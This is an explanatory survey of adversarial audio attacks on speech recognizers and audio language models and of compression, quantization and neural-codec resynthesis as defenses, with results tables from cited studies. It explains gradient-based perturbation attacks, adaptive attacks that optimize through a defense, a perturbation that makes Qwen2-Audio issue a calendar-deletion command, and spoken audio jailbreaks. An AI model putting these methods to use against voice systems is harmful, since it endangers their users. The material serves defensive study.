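# Compression, quantization and neural codec resynthesis as defenses against adversarial audio

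## What is adversarial audio, and why might lossy processing remove it?

Adversarial audio is a recording that an attacker has altered slightly so that a computer model gets it wrong. The attacker uses optimization to find a small signal, called the adversarial perturbation, and adds it to the waveform. A listener still hears the original sentence, perhaps with a faint hiss, but a speech recognizer transcribes different words, in the worst case ones the attacker chose.

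One family of defenses applies a lossy step to every recording before it reaches the recognizer. The step may round the samples to coarser values, lower the sampling rate, compress the file with MP3 or Opus (a codec common in internet calls), or rebuild the speech with a neural codec, a trained network that compresses audio to discrete codes and generates a new waveform from them. These defenses need no change to the recognizer. Lossy compression also happens when nobody intends it as a defense. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, point out that audio passes through at least one lossy codec on its way to a deployed voice system, because messaging apps re-encode voice notes and streaming services transcode uploads.

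### Finding a perturbation

A digital recording is a list of numbers. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer whose input is 16,000 numbers a second, each a 16-bit integer. DeepSpeech cuts the waveform into 50 frames a second and converts each frame to a description of its frequencies. A neural network processes the frames in order and, for each one, outputs the probability of every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. A decoding step then picks a likely sequence of symbols, merges consecutive repeats, then deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb".

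Engineers train such a network by computing the gradient, which is how the error would change if each internal weight changed a little, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the input audio, and use it to change the audio, as Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*.

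The standard recipe is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. For a waveform x with correct transcript y, it repeats this step many times:

δ ← clip[−ε, ε] ( δ + α · sign( ∇δ L(f(x + δ), y) ) )

Here δ is the perturbation, f is the recognizer, and L is a loss that grows as the output moves away from y. The gradient ∇δ L has one entry for each audio sample. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every sample moves up or down by the same small amount α. Clipping then limits each sample's total change to at most ε, a bound papers write as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The step increases the loss, but the method is called "descent" because it can be treated as descent on the negative loss. To force a particular phrase, the attacker replaces y with that phrase and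 subtracts the step, as Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) did in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, scaled each recording so that its loudest sample had the value 1, then limited changes to ε = 0.001, or about 33 steps out of 32,768 on a 16-bit scale. After 100 iterations of the attack, the base version of OpenAI's recognizer Whisper got 38.46% of words wrong, up from 5.25%. With random noise under the same bound, the error rate was 5.21%. At a bound of 0.02, the error rates were 95.52% for the attack and 6.14% for noise. The size of the change therefore does not explain the damage by itself, since a recognizer can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much quieter signal that was optimized to mislead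 it.

Making the recognizer output a chosen sentence takes more work. Carlini and Wagner minimized the perturbation's energy plus a weighted loss that falls as the target phrase becomes more likely. They also capped the perturbation's loudness and lowered the cap each time the attack succeeded. One example took up to 5,000 iterations and about an hour on a single graphics card. They tried ten wrong target phrases for each of 100 recordings, and every attempt succeeded.

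### Measuring how loud it is

Carlini and Wagner compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech, in decibels:

dBx(δ) = 20 · log10( max |δ| ) − 20 · log10( max |x| )

A quieter perturbation has a more negative value, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. Their attack averaged −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth of the speech peak. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval was wide, from −15 dB to −45 dB. Prescott and colleagues' bound of 0.001 is −60 dB on the same scale, but their attack only had to cause errors, which is much easier.

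Other papers report a signal-to-noise ratio. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) defines it as 20 · (log10 ‖x‖₂ − log10 ‖δ‖₂), which compares the total energy of the speech x with that of the perturbation δ and is positive when the speech is louder. Flipping the sign does not convert a peak-based measurement into this ratio. Speech has short loud peaks and long quiet stretches, while a perturbation with a cap on each sample tends to stay at a similar level throughout the clip, so the same pair of signals can score quite differently on peaks and on energy.

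Neither number measures whether a person would notice the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner expected a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible, and called theirs nearly inaudible. Qin and colleagues, including Carlini, later wrote that listeners can hear those perturbations.

### Speech language models as targets

A speech language model takes audio as input and can, for example, answer a spoken question or carry out a spoken command. There are two main designs. In the first, a continuous encoder turns the waveform into a grid of real numbers that the language model receives directly. Qwen2-Audio does this, using the encoder from Whisper-large-v3 and the language model Qwen-7B. In the second, a speech tokenizer turns the waveform into discrete symbols from a fixed list. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models (2025)*, a survey, divides these symbols into "phonetic tokens", which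 mainly carry what someone said, and codec tokens, which come from neural codecs and aim to reconstruct the sound faithfully. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features (2025)* describes a tokenizer that emits 25 tokens a second at 13 bits each, or 325 bits a second, and finds that continuous features need orders of magnitude more. A tokenizer is therefore a lossy step inside the model itself.

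With a continuous encoder, the gradient runs back to the waveform, so the method above applies almost unchanged. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) optimized two- to four-second noise clips that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" in all ten trials at each setting.

Optimized perturbations are only one way to misuse an audio-language model. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by whether they change the wording, the manner of speaking, the signal or the model's internal representations. In their tests on ten open models, harmful requests framed as a story and simply read aloud drew unsafe answers 37.6% of the time. A codec that preserves speech will also preserve those requests, so lossy processing can at best defend against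 attacks that change the signal.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack forces one chosen output, while an untargeted attack only has to cause errors. Carlini and Wagner somewhat underrated untargeted attacks on speech, which they thought mostly uninteresting because a misspelled word does little for an adversary. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to filter out hateful speech, where an uploader only needs to garble the transcript.

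Most of this research assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) defends this assumption by arguing that secrecy is a poor safeguard, because an attacker can often build a working copy of a hidden model by querying it and then attack the copy.

Whether the attacker knows about the defense matters more here than anything else about the attacker. A non-adaptive attack optimizes against the recognizer f alone, and the defender applies the lossy step C afterwards. An adaptive attack optimizes against the combination f(C(x)). This is harder because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), an early demonstration of compression as a defense, explicitly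 assumed a non-adaptive attacker, on the grounds that an adaptive attack is "prohibitively slow and often does not converge". Testing under that assumption can only show that a defense works against attackers who do not know about it.

Researchers score the results mainly by word error rate, which is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the reference transcript into the output, divided by the number of words in the reference. In an example from Eisenhofer and colleagues, "Play the Beatles" is transcribed as "Unlock the front door". That takes two substitutions and one insertion against three reference words, so the error rate is 100%. If the output were "Please unlock the front door", the rate would be 133%. Olivier and Raj raised the error rate of the smallest English-only Whisper model to 115%. Character error rate applies the same method to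 letters, although *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) divides by the length of the longer string, so its rate cannot exceed 100%.

Papers define attack success rate less consistently, so an 80% rate in one may mean something quite different from an 80% rate in another. Carlini and Wagner count only an exact match with the target phrase. Roh and colleagues accept any output that contains the target, and Feng and colleagues ask a judge model whether the answer was unsafe.

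### Why a lossy step might help

Codecs such as MP3 save space by dropping sound that people would not notice. Very low and very high tones need much more energy to be audible, a loud tone hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, and the ear misses softer sounds for a fraction of a second after a loud one. An attacker wants the perturbation to go unheard, and if they hide it where people would not notice it, the codec should remove it.

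An attack can rely on the same model of hearing as the codec used to defend against it. Schönherr and colleagues used the hearing thresholds from MP3's model of the ear to decide where their attack could add energy. They also suggested MP3 encoding as a simple countermeasure. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) took up the suggestion in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, reasoning that MP3 might remove exactly the inaudible ranges that contain the perturbation. Das and colleagues had already made the same conjecture about MP3 and a telephone speech codec.

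Lossy processing could also work because minimal perturbations are fragile. Carlini and Wagner report that random noise too weak to change the transcript of ordinary speech is enough to break their attack. Hussain and colleagues build on this, arguing that a transformation adds its own disturbance, which can overwhelm the carefully tuned one. If so, a codec could defeat the attack by disturbing the signal without removing anything from it, and an attacker could respond by making the perturbation a bit stronger.

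The argument for lossy processing also assumes that adversarial perturbations lie in inaudible ranges, which is often false. Projected gradient descent limits the change to each sample but doesn't account for human hearing, so its perturbations need not stay in those ranges. Even when an attack does hide there, removal may be incomplete. When Schönherr and colleagues ran some of their own adversarial examples through MP3, the attacker's phrase came out distorted, but the original words did not come back. They note that they had not trained their recognizer on MP3 audio, which may account for part of this.

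A defender can use lossy processing to clean audio or to detect attacks. In cleaning, the system transcribes only the processed audio and hopes to recover what the speaker said. For detection, Hussain and colleagues transcribe the recording before and after processing, and flag it as adversarial if the two transcripts differ by more than a set threshold. Detection can work even if processing doesn't recover the speaker's words, as long as it removes the attacker's words and preserves the words in honest recordings. To evade the check, an attacker who knows about it has to make both versions produce nearly the same transcript. Cleaning slightly degrades all honest speech, while detection wrongly rejects some honest recordings.

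An obvious worry about both uses is that an attacker can choose a perturbation the codec keeps. Roh and colleagues argue that the field has conflated what a codec discards with what it preserves. An attacker can exploit whatever the codec preserves, and the recognizer still has to rely on it. In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues similarly guessed that training a recognizer on MP3 audio would only move the weakness into the part of the sound that people can hear.

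Eisenhofer and colleagues treat that shift as the goal: they accept that adversarial examples will exist and try to make them audible to people. An attacker with full control of the input can always replace it with a plain recording of the command, so no processing that lets speech through can rule out every attack, but it may still force the attacker to use louder changes.

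## What does each transformation keep and discard?

Lossy transformations differ a lot in which parts of the signal they keep. Rounding removes small differences in sample values, downsampling removes high frequencies, and MP3 mainly removes detail that a listener is unlikely to notice. A neural codec keeps what it learned to reconstruct well during training.

### Bit-depth quantization

A 16-bit sample can take 65,536 values. Bit-depth quantization allows fewer, usually by rounding each sample x to the nearest multiple of a step q:

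Q(x) = q · round(x / q)

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried quantization steps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. Hussain and colleagues describe quantization by the number of bits kept. They settled on 6 bits, or 64 levels, which is a step of 1,024 on a 16-bit scale.

Quantization is meant to round away perturbations smaller than the step, but it can also enlarge them. Suppose the step is 256 and the attacker adds 100 to each sample. A sample of 1,000 becomes 1,100, and both values round to 1,024, so the perturbation disappears. A sample of 1,100 also rounds to 1,024, but the attacker's version, 1,200, rounds to 1,280, so the change grows from 100 to 256.

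The perturbation changes the rounded value only if it pushes the sample past a rounding boundary, which here is 1,152. If samples are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of +100 crosses one about 39% of the time. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 256 and the other samples stay the same, so the average change is still about 100. The quieter perturbations that Prescott and colleagues limited to about 33 steps would cross a boundary at most 13% of the time.

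Quantizing samples to multiples of 256 removes perturbations more effectively in silence than in louder passages. Every sample between −128 and 128 rounds to zero, so a perturbation of 100 on top of digital silence disappears, but so does very quiet speech. In louder passages, rounding shifts each sample of an unperturbed recording by up to 128, which a listener hears as a grainy hiss.

### Downsampling

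A digital recording needs at least two samples per cycle to represent a tone. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second (16 kHz) can therefore hold frequencies up to 8 kHz, and audio sampled at 8 kHz can hold frequencies up to 4 kHz. If a resampler converted 16 kHz audio to 8 kHz by only deleting every second sample, a 5 kHz tone would become a false 3 kHz tone, because both tones produce the same samples at the lower rate. A proper resampler avoids this by filtering out everything above 4 kHz before it drops samples.

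Most recognizers expect 16 kHz audio, so after downsampling, the defense converts the recording back to that rate. Interpolation fills in the missing samples but cannot recover the lost frequencies. Yang and colleagues downsampled from 16 to 8 kHz, which leaves the range from 4 to 8 kHz empty. Hussain and colleagues went down to 6 kHz, which keeps only the frequencies below 3 kHz.

Downsampling removes frequencies above a cutoff regardless of loudness, so it can remove a loud perturbation at 5 kHz and pass a faint one at 2 kHz unchanged. Speech remains intelligible because vowels lie mostly below 4 kHz, but consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy higher up, so the recognizer has less information to distinguish them. Downsampling is a linear filter, so an attacker can compute an exact gradient through it. That gradient is zero above the cutoff, so the optimization puts the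 perturbation below it.

Two other defenses also work mainly on frequency. Yang and colleagues smoothed the waveform by replacing each sample with the average or median of its neighbors, which weakens fast changes. Hussain and colleagues turned down the lowest and highest frequencies without removing them. They based the thresholds on the recording's typical frequency, so a deep voice and a high one get different filters.

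### MP3 and the bit budget

Uncompressed 16 kHz speech with 16-bit samples takes 256 kilobits a second (kbps). An MP3 encoder has to fit the audio into a much lower bitrate, so it must choose how to allocate the bits. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method of such "waveform codecs". The encoder converts the audio into coefficients, each giving the strength of one frequency over a short stretch of time. It then rounds the coefficients, which causes all of the loss, and packs the rounded numbers losslessly into as few bits as possible.

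Bit-depth quantization uses the same rounding step everywhere, while an MP3 encoder varies the step by frequency band and over time, using a model of hearing. The encoder can round coarsely near a loud tone because the tone hides, or masks, the rounding error, but it has to round finely in bands where a listener would notice the error. If a perturbation adds 3 to a coefficient that was zero, a step of 10 rounds the result back to zero, but a step of 1 leaves the perturbation unchanged. The same perturbation can therefore be removed in one band and kept in the next, and the bands that remove it change as the speaker moves from one sound to another.

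As the bitrate falls, the encoder uses larger quantization steps. It discards masked detail first, along with the highest frequencies, because codecs use most of their bits below 4 kHz, as Roh and colleagues note. At still lower bitrates, the rounding error rises above the masking threshold and becomes audible. At a high bitrate, the encoder may keep even inaudible sounds, including a hidden perturbation. A claim that MP3 stops an attack is therefore hard to interpret without the bitrate.

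### Linear prediction, AMR and Opus

Speech codecs save more bits by using a model of the voice. Air passing the vocal cords makes a buzz or a hiss, and the throat and mouth shape it into a particular sound. Linear predictive coding describes this with one equation:

x(n) = a₁·x(n−1) + a₂·x(n−2) + … + aₚ·x(n−p) + e(n)

Each sample x(n) is a weighted sum of the p samples before it, plus a remainder e(n) called the excitation. The weights a₁ to aₚ represent the shape of the vocal tract, and the excitation represents the buzz or hiss. For each short window of audio, the encoder uses ordinary linear regression to find the weights that minimize the energy in e(n). The exact weights and excitation together reproduce the original waveform, so a codec loses information only when it simplifies either of them.

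Hussain and colleagues replace the excitation with random noise. They use 20 weights for each 25-millisecond window and start a new window every 12.5 milliseconds. At 16 kHz, that is 20 numbers for every 200 new samples. The noise has no regular pulses, so the speaker's pitch disappears and the result sounds like a whisper. They argue that an attacker would have to put the perturbation into the weights, which would mean changing the phonetic content of the speech. But the weights are continuous numbers, and a small change to the waveform will usually change them slightly. Only testing an attack can show whether such small changes can alter a transcript.

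AMR, the mobile phone codec that Das and colleagues tried alongside MP3, keeps an approximation of the excitation. In its method, code-excited linear prediction, the encoder searches a codebook of candidate excitations for one that brings the output close to the original, then transmits that candidate's number. The wideband version runs at about 6 to 24 kbps, according to *Variational Speech Waveform Compression to Catalyze Semantic Communications* (2022). At the lower rates, the excitation gets much cruder, while the broad shape of the spectrum, which identifies vowels, suffers less. The original narrowband AMR works on 8 kHz audio, so it also includes the downsampling described above.

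Opus contains both kinds of codec. Valin, Vos and Terriberry (2012), in *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec*, explain that linear prediction is more efficient for the low frequencies of speech, while a transform like the one in MP3 is better for music and for the higher frequencies of speech. Opus can run either layer alone, or use linear prediction below 8 kHz and the transform above. They say the transform layer is not useful for speech that stays below 8 kHz, which includes all speech sampled at 16 kHz. Music should go through the transform layer. Opus may therefore process a perturbation hidden in a song quite differently from one hidden in a spoken sentence.

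At very low bitrates, Opus narrows the range of frequencies it encodes. *Opus Recommended Settings*, a guide on the Xiph.Org Foundation's wiki, lists the rough bitrate that a voice needs for each range: 16 kbps for sound up to 20 kHz, 14 kbps up to 12 kHz, 10 kbps up to 8 kHz, 9 kbps up to 6 kHz, and 6 kbps up to 4 kHz. The IETF, a standards body, recommends a higher bitrate of 16 to 20 kbps for speech up to 8 kHz. A speech recognizer that takes audio sampled at 16 kHz uses only frequencies up to 8 kHz. By the wiki's figures, Opus keeps that whole range until the bitrate drops below about 10 kbps, and only encodes it less precisely.

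The lowest bitrate in the Opus standard is 6 kbps, but Prescott and colleagues report running Opus at 4.5 kbps to match their neural codecs, so it is unclear what rate their encoder produced. The standard specifies only how a decoder must behave, so two compliant encoders can discard different information at the same bitrate. An attack tuned to one encoder may therefore not transfer fully to the other.

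### Mel-spectrogram inversion

A mel spectrogram records the strength of each frequency band over time. To compute one, a program cuts the audio into short overlapping windows and finds the strength and phase of every frequency in each window. Phase is the point in a tone's cycle at which it starts. The program discards the phase, pools neighboring frequencies into bands that get wider as frequency rises, roughly as hearing does, and takes logarithms. For example, a 400-sample window gives 201 frequencies, while Hussain and colleagues kept 80 bands.

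Inversion turns this back into sound. The program uses an approximate inverse to spread each band's energy over its original frequencies, and then has to estimate the phases. The common Griffin–Lim algorithm starts with arbitrary phases and adjusts them repeatedly until the overlapping windows are roughly consistent.

Discarding phase removes little that affects many recognizers, because they discard it too. Whisper starts by computing its own mel spectrogram, so a perturbation that affects Whisper must already show up in the band strengths, which this defense largely keeps. Most of the disruption comes from rebuilding the audio. Hussain and colleagues point out that errors in estimating the strengths and phases make the recognizer's features for the rebuilt audio differ from those for the original. An attacker can include those errors in the optimization, because every step of the inversion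 can be written in differentiable form.

The two reconstruction methods, mel inversion and linear predictive coding, are also much slower than simple rounding. Hussain and colleagues timed all three on an ordinary processor. Rounding took 0.001 seconds per clip, mel inversion 0.57 seconds and linear predictive coding 0.78 seconds. The DeepSpeech recognizer itself took 2.54 seconds.

### Neural codecs

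A neural codec learns from examples what to keep. Engineers train its encoder network, quantizer and decoder network together to make the output resemble the input. In Meta's EnCodec, the encoder shortens the waveform in four stages, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so each output frame covers 320 samples. At 24,000 samples a second, that gives 75 frames a second. Each frame is a list of 128 numbers (*EnCodecMAE*, 2023), and the decoder reverses the process to produce a waveform.

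The quantizer sits between the two networks. The simplest kind would store a codebook of typical frames and replace each frame with the number of its nearest entry. Zeghidour and colleagues explain why this fails at useful bitrates. A codec running at 6 kbps with 75 frames a second has 80 bits for each frame, and a single codebook using all 80 would need 2⁸⁰ entries, which no computer could store.

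Residual vector quantization (RVQ) solves this by quantizing in stages. With E for the encoder, G for the decoder and Cₖ for the k-th of N codebooks, the steps are:

- r₁ = E(x)
- qₖ = the entry of Cₖ nearest to rₖ
- rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ
- x̂ = G(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)

The first codebook gives a rough match, and each later one encodes the error that remains. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each provide 80 bits with only 8,192 entries in total, whereas a single 80-bit codebook would need 2^80 entries, too many to store.

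Suppose each frame has two numbers instead of 128, the encoder outputs (7.2, 3.3), and the nearest entry in the first codebook is (8, 4). The residual is (−0.8, −0.7). If the second codebook contains (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), the entry nearest the residual is (−1, −1). The decoder receives the sum of the two chosen entries, (7, 3), which is much closer to the original frame than (8, 4) was.

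Now suppose a perturbation moves the frame to (7.2, 4.4). The codec still selects (8, 4) from the first codebook, so with only one codebook it would remove the perturbation and give the same output as before. But the residual is now (−0.8, 0.4), and the codec selects (−1, 1) from the second codebook. With two codebooks, the decoder therefore receives (7, 5) instead of (7, 3). The second codebook, which made the speech more accurate, also let the perturbation through and increased it from 1.1 to 2, much as in the rounding example.

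A perturbation can also change the first code if the original frame lies close to a boundary between two codebook entries. The first stage's output then changes by a large amount, and every later stage starts from a different residual. An attacker who can optimize through the codec can search for such perturbations.

### Bitrate and depth

The bitrate follows from three numbers, as *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) sets out:

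bitrate = frames per second × number of codebooks × log₂(entries per codebook)

An EnCodec codebook has 1,024 entries, so identifying one takes 10 bits. At 75 frames a second with six codebooks, the codec produces 75 × 6 × 10 = 4,500 bits a second, or 4.5 kbps. The same calculation gives the bitrates of DAC, Descript's codec, and of Mimi, which supplies the audio tokens for the spoken dialogue model Moshi.

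| Codec and setting | Frames per second | Codebooks | Bits per codebook | Bitrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 75 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 kbps |
| EnCodec, all codebooks | 75 | 32 | 10 | 24 kbps |
| DAC for 44.1 kHz audio | 86 | 9 | 10 | 7.7 kbps |
| Mimi as used in Moshi | 12.5 | 8 | 11 | 1.1 kbps |
| Mimi, all codebooks | 12.5 | 32 | 11 | 4.4 kbps |

A single trained codec can run with different numbers of codebooks because engineers vary the number during training. Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023), who introduced DAC in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, report that this helps order the codes from most to least significant, with each further codebook adding finer detail. In *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) trained EnCodec at 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 kbps, which corresponds to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 codebooks.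 Prescott and colleagues compare codecs at six codebooks, which falls between two of these settings, so EnCodec's decoder may do slightly worse there than its bitrate would suggest.

Using too few codebooks damages the speech itself. When Défossez and colleagues asked listeners to rate clean speech out of 100, EnCodec scored 49 at 1.5 kbps, 67 at 3 kbps, 83 at 6 kbps and 91 at 12 kbps. The uncompressed original scored 96. With only two codebooks, many different sounds end up with the same codes, and the decoder has to produce something typical of all of them. This is likely to remove a perturbation along with some of the detail needed to recognize the speech.

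With more codebooks, the codec can represent smaller differences, whether they come from the speaker or the attacker. Six codebooks allow 2⁶⁰ combinations for each frame, or about a billion billion, so the codes are far from coarse even though they are discrete. The training data also matters. Défossez and colleagues trained EnCodec on speech, noisy speech, music and general sounds, often mixed together, so it learned to rebuild background noise as well as voices. A codec trained this way treats a faint perturbation as another sound to reproduce. By contrast, Zeghidour and colleagues trained one version of their codec, SoundStream, to remove background noise while compressing.

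Bitrate is a poor measure of how much speech a codec keeps. At 6 kbps, Opus scored 30 and EnCodec scored 83 in the same listening test. Défossez and colleagues could also reduce EnCodec's bitrate from 6 kbps to about 4.1 kbps by packing the codes more efficiently, without changing the decoded audio. Neural codecs do not always sound better, however. *Evaluation of Audio Compression Codecs* (2025) found that DAC shrank files to about 2% of their original size, but with worse perceptual quality than every traditional codec in the comparison.

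Mimi modifies the plain residual scheme. According to *Moshi* (2024), its developers trained the first codebook to match the features of WavLM, a network that learned to represent speech from unlabeled recordings, so that the first code mainly carries phonetic content. Doing this in the first stage of an ordinary RVQ hurt the sound quality, because the later stages had to encode whatever it left out. The developers therefore run the phonetic codebook in parallel with the others, which start from the full frame instead of a residual, and the decoder adds the outputs together. Keeping only Mimi's first codebook would therefore remove mostly the voice and the acoustic detail, whereas keeping only EnCodec's first would leave a coarse version of the whole sound. Moshi uses eight codebooks in all, while another speech model, CSM, uses 32, according to *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech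 synthesis* (2026).

The encoder and decoder of a neural codec are differentiable, but picking the nearest codebook entry has zero slope, as rounding does. This is also a problem when training a codec. Défossez and colleagues got around it by computing gradients as if the quantizer returned its input unchanged, and an attacker can do the same.

In the table below, a step counts as differentiable if an attacker can compute a useful gradient through it without substituting an approximation.

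| Transformation | What it discards | Differentiable? | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth quantization | Differences between samples that round to the same value | No | No |
| Downsampling | Everything above half the new sampling rate | Yes | No |
| MP3 | Masked sounds and high frequencies first, then audible detail as the bitrate falls | No, because of the rounding | No |
| AMR | Detail in the excitation; in the narrowband version, also everything above 4 kHz | No, because of the codebook search | No |
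| Opus | Fine detail, then the upper frequencies at very low bitrates | No, because of the rounding | No |
| Mel-spectrogram inversion | Phase and the differences between frequencies within a band | Yes, if written in differentiable form | Only if the phase estimate starts from random values |
| Linear predictive coding with noise | The exact excitation, including pitch | Yes, for any fixed noise signal | Yes |
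| Neural codec (EnCodec, DAC, Mimi) | Whatever the chosen number of codebooks cannot represent | No, because of the codebook choice | No |

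## How did the defenses do against attacks that ignored them?

In one of the first tests, compression stopped every attack. Das and colleagues took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset and used Carlini and Wagner's method to make five adversarial versions of each. Every version had a different target phrase, picked at random from the same dataset. DeepSpeech transcribed the target phrase exactly in 92.45% of the 500 cases without compression, and in none after AMR or MP3 compression.

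### Blocking the attacker's phrase and recovering the speaker's words

The transcripts were still poor, as the word error rates show.

| Processing | Word error rate, no attack | Word error rate, under attack | Attacker's phrase transcribed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

Keeping the attacker's phrase out of the transcript is therefore much easier than recovering what the speaker said. That may be enough for a voice assistant, because a garbled command usually does nothing. But in Olivier and Raj's example of a platform that filters hateful speech, the uploader only wants the transcript to be garbled, and it still would be with these defenses.

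The 0% also depends on a strict definition of success. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the transcript contained no errors, so a single wrong letter in the attacker's phrase counted as a successful defense. They did not report how close the failed attacks came or the bitrate of either codec.

AMR damaged clean speech more than MP3 did but protected better against the attack. Without an attack, AMR raised the error rate by 11.9 percentage points and MP3 raised it by 3.1. The attack added a further 17.8 points after AMR and 38 points after MP3, compared with 91.8 points with no processing. By that measure, AMR removed about four-fifths of the attack's effect and MP3 about three-fifths.

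### Does MP3 remove the perturbation or disturb it?

Andronic and colleagues tested MP3 compression against an untargeted attack on four versions of one recognizer. They trained the first on uncompressed speech and the others on MP3 audio at 128, 64 and 24 kbps. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large gradient step instead of many small ones. They altered the recognizer's input features, a log-mel spectrogram, so they had to convert the result back into sound before compressing it.

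Converting the altered features into sound reduced errors more than MP3 compression did. The recognizer trained on uncompressed speech had a character error rate of 17.8% on clean recordings and 70.5% on the altered features. Converting the features into sound lowered the rate to 62.2%, and compressing that sound at 24 kbps lowered it to 57.4%. The paper's reported relative reduction of 18.58% combines both steps, and MP3 accounts for only 4.8 points of the 13.1-point drop. Training on compressed audio made little difference. MP3 contributed 5.2 to 6.6 points for the three recognizers trained that way, and all four ended with error rates between 55.3% and 58.4%.

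As a control, Andronic and colleagues also tested MP3 on ordinary noise, where it should help if it simply filters noise out. They added white, pink or brown noise or overlapping voices to clean speech, each at six levels of loudness. MP3 made the transcripts worse in all 24 cases. With white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, for example, the error rate rose from 32.7% to 51.2%.

They conclude that MP3 reduces adversarial noise specifically. Their signal-to-noise measurements seem to support this, since most attacked recordings had a negative ratio before compression and a positive one afterwards. However, a negative ratio means the perturbation had more energy than the speech, so the experiment does little to test the idea that MP3 removes perturbations hidden where people cannot hear them. The control fits equally well with the view that adversarial perturbations are fragile, since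 MP3's own errors could disrupt them but would only add to ordinary noise.

### Stronger attacks that still ignore the defense

The widest comparison of codecs comes from speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 kinds of processing on a system that had to tell ten speakers apart. They used 1,000 recordings and optimized the attacks against the system without any of this processing.

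One of their attacks searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the system identify the wrong speaker. Its confidence setting can require the wrong speaker to score higher than the correct one by a given margin. They also ran projected gradient descent for ten steps, limiting the change in each sample to 0.002 of full scale. The table gives the percentage of recordings whose speaker the system still identified correctly. The decibel figures are signal-to-noise ratios, so a lower number means a louder perturbation. Speex is an older internet speech codec that Opus succeeded, and AAC is a general audio codec similar to MP3.

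| Processing | No attack | Smallest perturbation (53 dB) | Perturbation with a margin (42 dB) | Projected gradient descent (33 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bitrate | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MP3, 24 kbps | 96.4% | 87.6% | 29.3% | 0% |
| AAC, 15 kbps | 92.7% | 83.6% | 51.1% | 2.8% |
| AMR, 6.6 kbps | 96.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 6.4% |
| Speex, 11 kbps | 93.8% | 88.1% | 59.6% | 7.2% |
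| Opus, 8 kbps | 88.6% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 17.4% |
| Rounding to multiples of 512 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 61.2% |
| Added random noise (16 dB) | 89.2% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 77.8% |

Every codec undid most of the smallest perturbations, but none did well against projected gradient descent. An attacker can therefore defeat these codecs without knowing they are there, by continuing to optimize the perturbation after the system gives a wrong answer.

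Loudness alone does not explain the difference. The single-step method that Andronic and colleagues used was louder, at 28.5 dB, but the five constant-bitrate codecs in the table kept accuracy between 53% and 72% against it. Chen and colleagues found that a single step leaves the recording close to the boundary between two speakers, where a small disturbance can push it back across. Repeated steps move it much further away. Tests that use only single-step attacks, or attacks that stop at the first success, will make a codec look better than it is.

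Random noise protected better than any of the codecs, although it removes nothing from the signal. This is good evidence for the fragility explanation, at least in this system. The noise was about 17 dB louder than the perturbation from projected gradient descent, and it seems to have masked the perturbation but not the speaker's voice.

MP3's protection also depended on the encoder's settings. At a variable bitrate, the encoder uses as many bits as it needs to reach a chosen quality. This setting hardly reduced accuracy on clean recordings, but it also preserved the perturbation, and the protection disappeared as soon as the attacker required a margin. The speech codecs provided more protection for the accuracy they lost. AMR and 24 kbps MP3 reduced accuracy on clean recordings by about the same amount, but AMR protected better against all three attacks in the table.

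### Detecting attacks instead of undoing them

In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tried detection on a small model that recognizes single spoken words. They flagged a recording as adversarial if processing it changed the word the model recognized, much as Hussain and colleagues later did with whole transcripts.

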